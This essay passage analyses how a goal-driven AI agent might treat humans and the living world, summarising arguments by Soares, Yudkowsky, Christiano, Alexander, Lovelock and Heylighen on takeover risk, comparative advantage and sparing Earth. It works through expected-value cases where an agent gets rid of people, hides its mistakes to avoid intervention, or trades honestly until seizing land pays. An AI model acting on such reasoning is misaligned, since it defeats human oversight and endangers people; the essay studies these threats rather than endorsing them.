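If an agent seeks more intelligence, whether as a means or as a final goal, it will need energy, materials and freedom from interference (P4), so it will affect people and the natural environment (C2). Whether it harms or helps them depends on how they affect its goals. People might use resources the agent wants, be able to stop it, do useful work for it or interest it, and living things might keep the planet cool enough for it. Several of these can be true at once.

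### People as obstacles

People can switch an agent off, change its goals or build a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that people themselves might pose no threat to a superintelligence, but that people who have built one could build another.

*The Veto Variable* compares four ways an agent could respond to the risk that people will stop it: accepting human control, becoming indispensable, influencing people so that they are less likely to intervene, and getting rid of them. Suppose an agent could achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interfered, and this risk lowers its expected result to 90 if it accepts human control. If it could achieve only 40 without the electricity, repairs and chips that people supply, getting rid of them would be worse for it than accepting their control, even if the attempt were certain to succeed.

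Now suppose the agent becomes able to supply most of these things itself and could achieve 95 units without people, compared with 90 with them. If a failed attempt to get rid of people would leave it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 95% (90 ÷ 95). Harsher penalties wouldn't deter it further, because it already stands to lose everything. To deter it further, people would have to make success less likely or keep the agent dependent on them, and dependence tends to shrink as an agent becomes more capable.

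This reasoning applies only to an agent that sees human intervention purely as a loss. If the risk of interference reduces the agent's expected success by 10 units, but people also catch mistakes that would reduce it by 15, the agent is better off under their control. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be has a similar reason to accept correction. It is an open question how many real systems would regard their goals as settled.

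An agent whose goal requires people to be alive and well can't get rid of them without defeating that goal. It could still weaken their control over it, for example by hiding its mistakes so that they never see a reason to intervene. On some accounts of welfare, this would itself harm people, because control over their own affairs is part of living well. But if the agent's designer measured welfare only by health and reported happiness, the agent would have no reason to avoid this harm.

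### Energy, land and materials

Even if people and wildlife pose no threat to an agent, they may use things it wants. Soares notes that plants and animals contain energy, and recalls calculating that burning the living things on a square metre of land would release about ten times the energy that the land receives from sunlight in a day. The agent could collect this energy only once. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the sunlight would gather as much in 50 days and then continue for years. A patient agent would therefore value the land under a forest more than the wood, although an agent in a hurry might burn the wood first.

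An agent could also harm living things without wanting anything they have. In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more plausible than machines blocking out the Sun. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If machines on Earth used 60 times as much and got it from nuclear reactors, the extra heat would warm the planet roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Energy use that doubled every year would reach that level in about six years.

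An agent that could build in space would have much more energy to use, since the Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that this abundance wouldn't protect us. A man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, although that is the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's share of sunlight. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would get slightly less energy if it left a gap for the Earth, so it would leave one only if it valued something here.

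Christiano replies that an agent would need to care only slightly about people to make such a small sacrifice. He estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. People would spend a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on almost anything, including the environment and the good treatment of fictional characters. An AI might easily care that much about the civilisation that made it.

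Yudkowsky answers that a rich man who gave $77 to random causes would run out of money long before covering every possible cause. The objection is weaker for an AI trained on human writing, because people are not a random cause to it. But an AI can know a great deal about people without caring about them. Soares thinks making an AI care slightly about people is almost as hard as making it care a lot. An AI might also preserve an altered version of us, as people who protect wild land might still change it to suit their tastes.

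Sparing the Earth would take few of an AI system's resources, which makes human survival more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought conflict between AI systems was more likely to cause those deaths than complete indifference to people.

### People as partners

Some economists expect people to remain useful to AI systems that are better than they are at everything. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade if each specialises in the work for which it gives up least. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

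| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total time without trade | Total time with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time each country takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns by making hot dogs. It sends Freedonia 15 hot dogs in return for 30 buns, and both countries save time.

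Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the principle to AI. People have limited time and AI systems have limited computing power, so an AI might leave some work to people even if it could do that work better, because its computing power is more useful elsewhere.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. Suppose the people living on one hectare do work worth 10 units to an agent, and the agent could get 1,000 units by using the hectare as a power site. The agent would gain 990 units by taking the land, so trade lasts only while taking it would also cause the agent losses of more than 990 units. Those losses could come from resistance, punishment, losing other trading partners, and losing anything the agent values about the people who live there.

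If the people became twice as productive, the threshold would fall only to 980. They might still have a comparative advantage in some task, but it wouldn't protect them. Patience can also make trade less secure. If the 10 and the 1,000 are yearly amounts and the agent has to fight for the land only once, an agent planning ten years ahead would gain 9,900 by taking it.

Soares compares people to horses and cows. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and people keep many of the remaining ones because they like them. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. An agent with better technology might replace its human partners with machines that do more work with fewer resources.

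Wages can also fall too low to live on while trade continues. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not how much anyone earns. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they too have a comparative advantage in something.

The economist Noah Smith, who makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this makes his argument a prediction about politics, rather than a mathematical proof that people will always find work. The prediction holds only while governments can enforce their decisions on AI systems and their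 owners.

Trade also requires two parties to make and keep an agreement. One reader of *Comparative advantage and AI* suggested that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if they could bargain with them, because killing them could be quicker. An agent that thinks much faster than people might likewise find negotiating with them slow. The slowness would matter less if machines bargained for both sides, but people would then depend on the machines that represented them.

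### People as objects of interest

When Elon Musk introduced his AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that the Earth is far more interesting than Mars. If he is right, an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake would have a reason to keep people alive even if it didn't need their work.

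The writer Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. Interest doesn't imply concern for welfare. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity miserable to compare it with the other half. It might also lose interest, as scientists have after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and then going back to other experiments.

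An AI interested in studying people would not need many of them. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate most percentages to within about three points, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Alexander suggests that an AI might scan everyone, destroy the originals because they are inconvenient, and study simplified simulations instead.

Musk's argument is stronger if the agent is curious about whole societies and their histories, which a sample can't capture. Biologists protect some habitats partly because they can learn things from an intact forest that they can't learn from a collection of specimens. Even then, the agent would have to prefer watching people to every other use of the same resources. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, written to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it wouldn't, because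 happy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. Their *Resources for Chapter 5* claims more broadly that, for almost any problem, people aren't the most efficient solution.

Alexander also doubts that developers could give an AI the curiosity they intended. An AI rewarded for exploring might find lost cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons, but it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. It could satisfy that goal by destroying the solar system, because there is nothing left to find out about empty space. An AI that had learned to value complexity might prefer random noise to people, since noise is harder to predict.

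Alexander admires curiosity and objects only to making it an AI's sole goal. People can tell an AI that follows orders to try being curious, and later tell it to stop. If curiosity is its only goal, its builders may have no way to reverse that choice.

### A living Earth as a shared need

James Lovelock, the scientist who originated Gaia theory, thought that intelligent machines would need the living world. According to the theory, living things interact with the rocks, oceans and air in ways that keep the Earth habitable. In his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted an age of machines far more intelligent than people. In an extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he explains that he expects no war between machines and people because both would need to keep the planet cool.

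Lovelock argues that as the Sun slowly grows brighter, living things help keep the Earth cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Tiny sea creatures, for example, lock it into shells that become chalk. An asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption could destroy so much life that this process failed. Carbon dioxide would then build up, more water would evaporate, and the water vapour would trap still more heat. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract, Lovelock puts the limit at an average temperature of 47°C. Beyond it, he thinks, the Earth would become like Venus, and even silicon-based intelligence would face impossible conditions.

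Lovelock conceded several points that weaken the argument. The Earth's average temperature is now about 15°C, and he thought it very unlikely to approach 47°C in the imaginable future. The Sun will take several hundred million years to overheat the planet. He told Discover that machines might not worry about something so distant, because they would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and a year might seem to them like 10,000 years.

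Machines might find another way to stay cool. Lovelock said in the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock* (2019) that they could put mirrors in space to reflect sunlight, or eventually move somewhere more comfortable, though he thought nowhere else in the solar system was better than Earth. The extract says only that machines will need the living world "initially at least".

Even if machines needed the living world, they might not need people. Plants and plankton remove carbon dioxide without human help. Lovelock told Science Focus that people help regulate the planet mainly through their intelligence. A far more intelligent machine could presumably make that contribution itself, and if it wanted to keep the Earth cool, it might see human industry as a cause of warming.

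Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022) objects that Gaia can keep the peace only if it is a real power and not a metaphor. Lovelock doesn't need to assume this, because two groups can each have reason to protect the planet even if it has no power to reconcile them. But a shared need doesn't settle who makes the sacrifices or who is in charge, and countries that share an atmosphere still go to war.

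Lovelock didn't expect people and machines to be equals either. He thought machines might view people much as people view plants, and might put some of us on display, as London's Kew Gardens does with plants. Euronews (2019) reports that he expected machines to remain dominant and thought their age would probably be the last era of life on Earth. His argument gives machines a reason to protect some living things for a while, but it doesn't imply that people will be free or numerous.

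### Would an agent with many values treat people better?

Most of these dangers involve an agent that judges everything by one goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that such an agent couldn't be intelligent enough to threaten humanity. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has more possible sequences of moves than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers even more possibilities, so any intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of them.

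Living things are guided by many partly separate values, such as hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment. Each draws attention to something that matters, and each can restrain the others. Heylighen thinks language models have absorbed a similar mixture from human writing. He argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never include human bodies among the raw materials, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. An agent that valued only paperclips would lack this guidance and would have to consider an endless list of obstacles, such as earthquakes, rust, tree roots and nesting birds.

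This is a good reason to doubt that a highly adaptable agent would have only one simple goal. But an agent can limit which possibilities it considers without caring about people. Chess programs search a tiny fraction of the possible games, are built only to win, and beat every human player. An agent in the wider world could likewise deal with only the few most likely obstacles.

Giving an agent many values may not protect people either. Humans have many values, including a love of nature, and have still driven other species to extinction. In the example of the hectare, an agent with one value or fifty would leave the land alone only if its concern for the people there and the other drawbacks of taking the land added up to more than 990.

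Heylighen's view is generally reassuring, with one exception. If agents could copy themselves, and selection favoured those that made the most copies, they might evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. This resembles Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI.

### Weak, strong and unrivalled agents

The effect on people also depends on how powerful the agent is. A weak agent needs people for electricity and repairs, and they can stop it. A strong agent can meet most of its own needs but has human or artificial rivals. An even stronger agent has no rivals, and nobody can stop it.

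| Why people or nature matter | Weak agent | Strong agent with rivals | Unrivalled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can interfere | Usually does better by complying | May try to disable them | Can prevent interference without killing anyone |
| They use resources | Has to buy or request what it needs | May seize resources to keep up | Can spare the Earth at little cost, if it cares to |
| They do useful work | Trades because it needs the work | Trades while taking their land costs more | Trades only if it can't make better workers |
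| They are interesting | Studies them with their cooperation | May put competition before study | Studies them on its own terms |
| They keep the Earth cool | Shares the need | May neglect it during a conflict | May cool the Earth without them |

A weak agent can be more dangerous than a powerful one. Christiano thinks a weak agent that tried to take over might kill many people because it had no easier way to overcome their resistance. One participant in the same discussion suggested that a very powerful agent could instead assign several AI guards to every person, using little energy compared with what a human body needs.

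A short delay can leave an agent far behind a rival. Suppose two agents have equal industrial capacity and each doubles it every month. If one stops growing for a month to avoid ruining the climate, its share of their total capacity falls from a half to a third. An agent with no rival that expected to use the same resources for a billion years would lose less than a ten-billionth of that time by waiting a month. It might therefore protect the Earth even if it cared very little about people, whereas an agent with a rival might damage the Earth despite caring about them quite a lot.

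An agent's treatment of people can therefore change as it gains power, even if its goals stay the same. While taking the hectare would use up 2,000 units, the agent will trade peacefully with the people who live there. If better technology reduces that to 500, it will take the land. Its neighbours would have had no warning from its years of honest trading, because an agent that cared about them would have behaved the same way.
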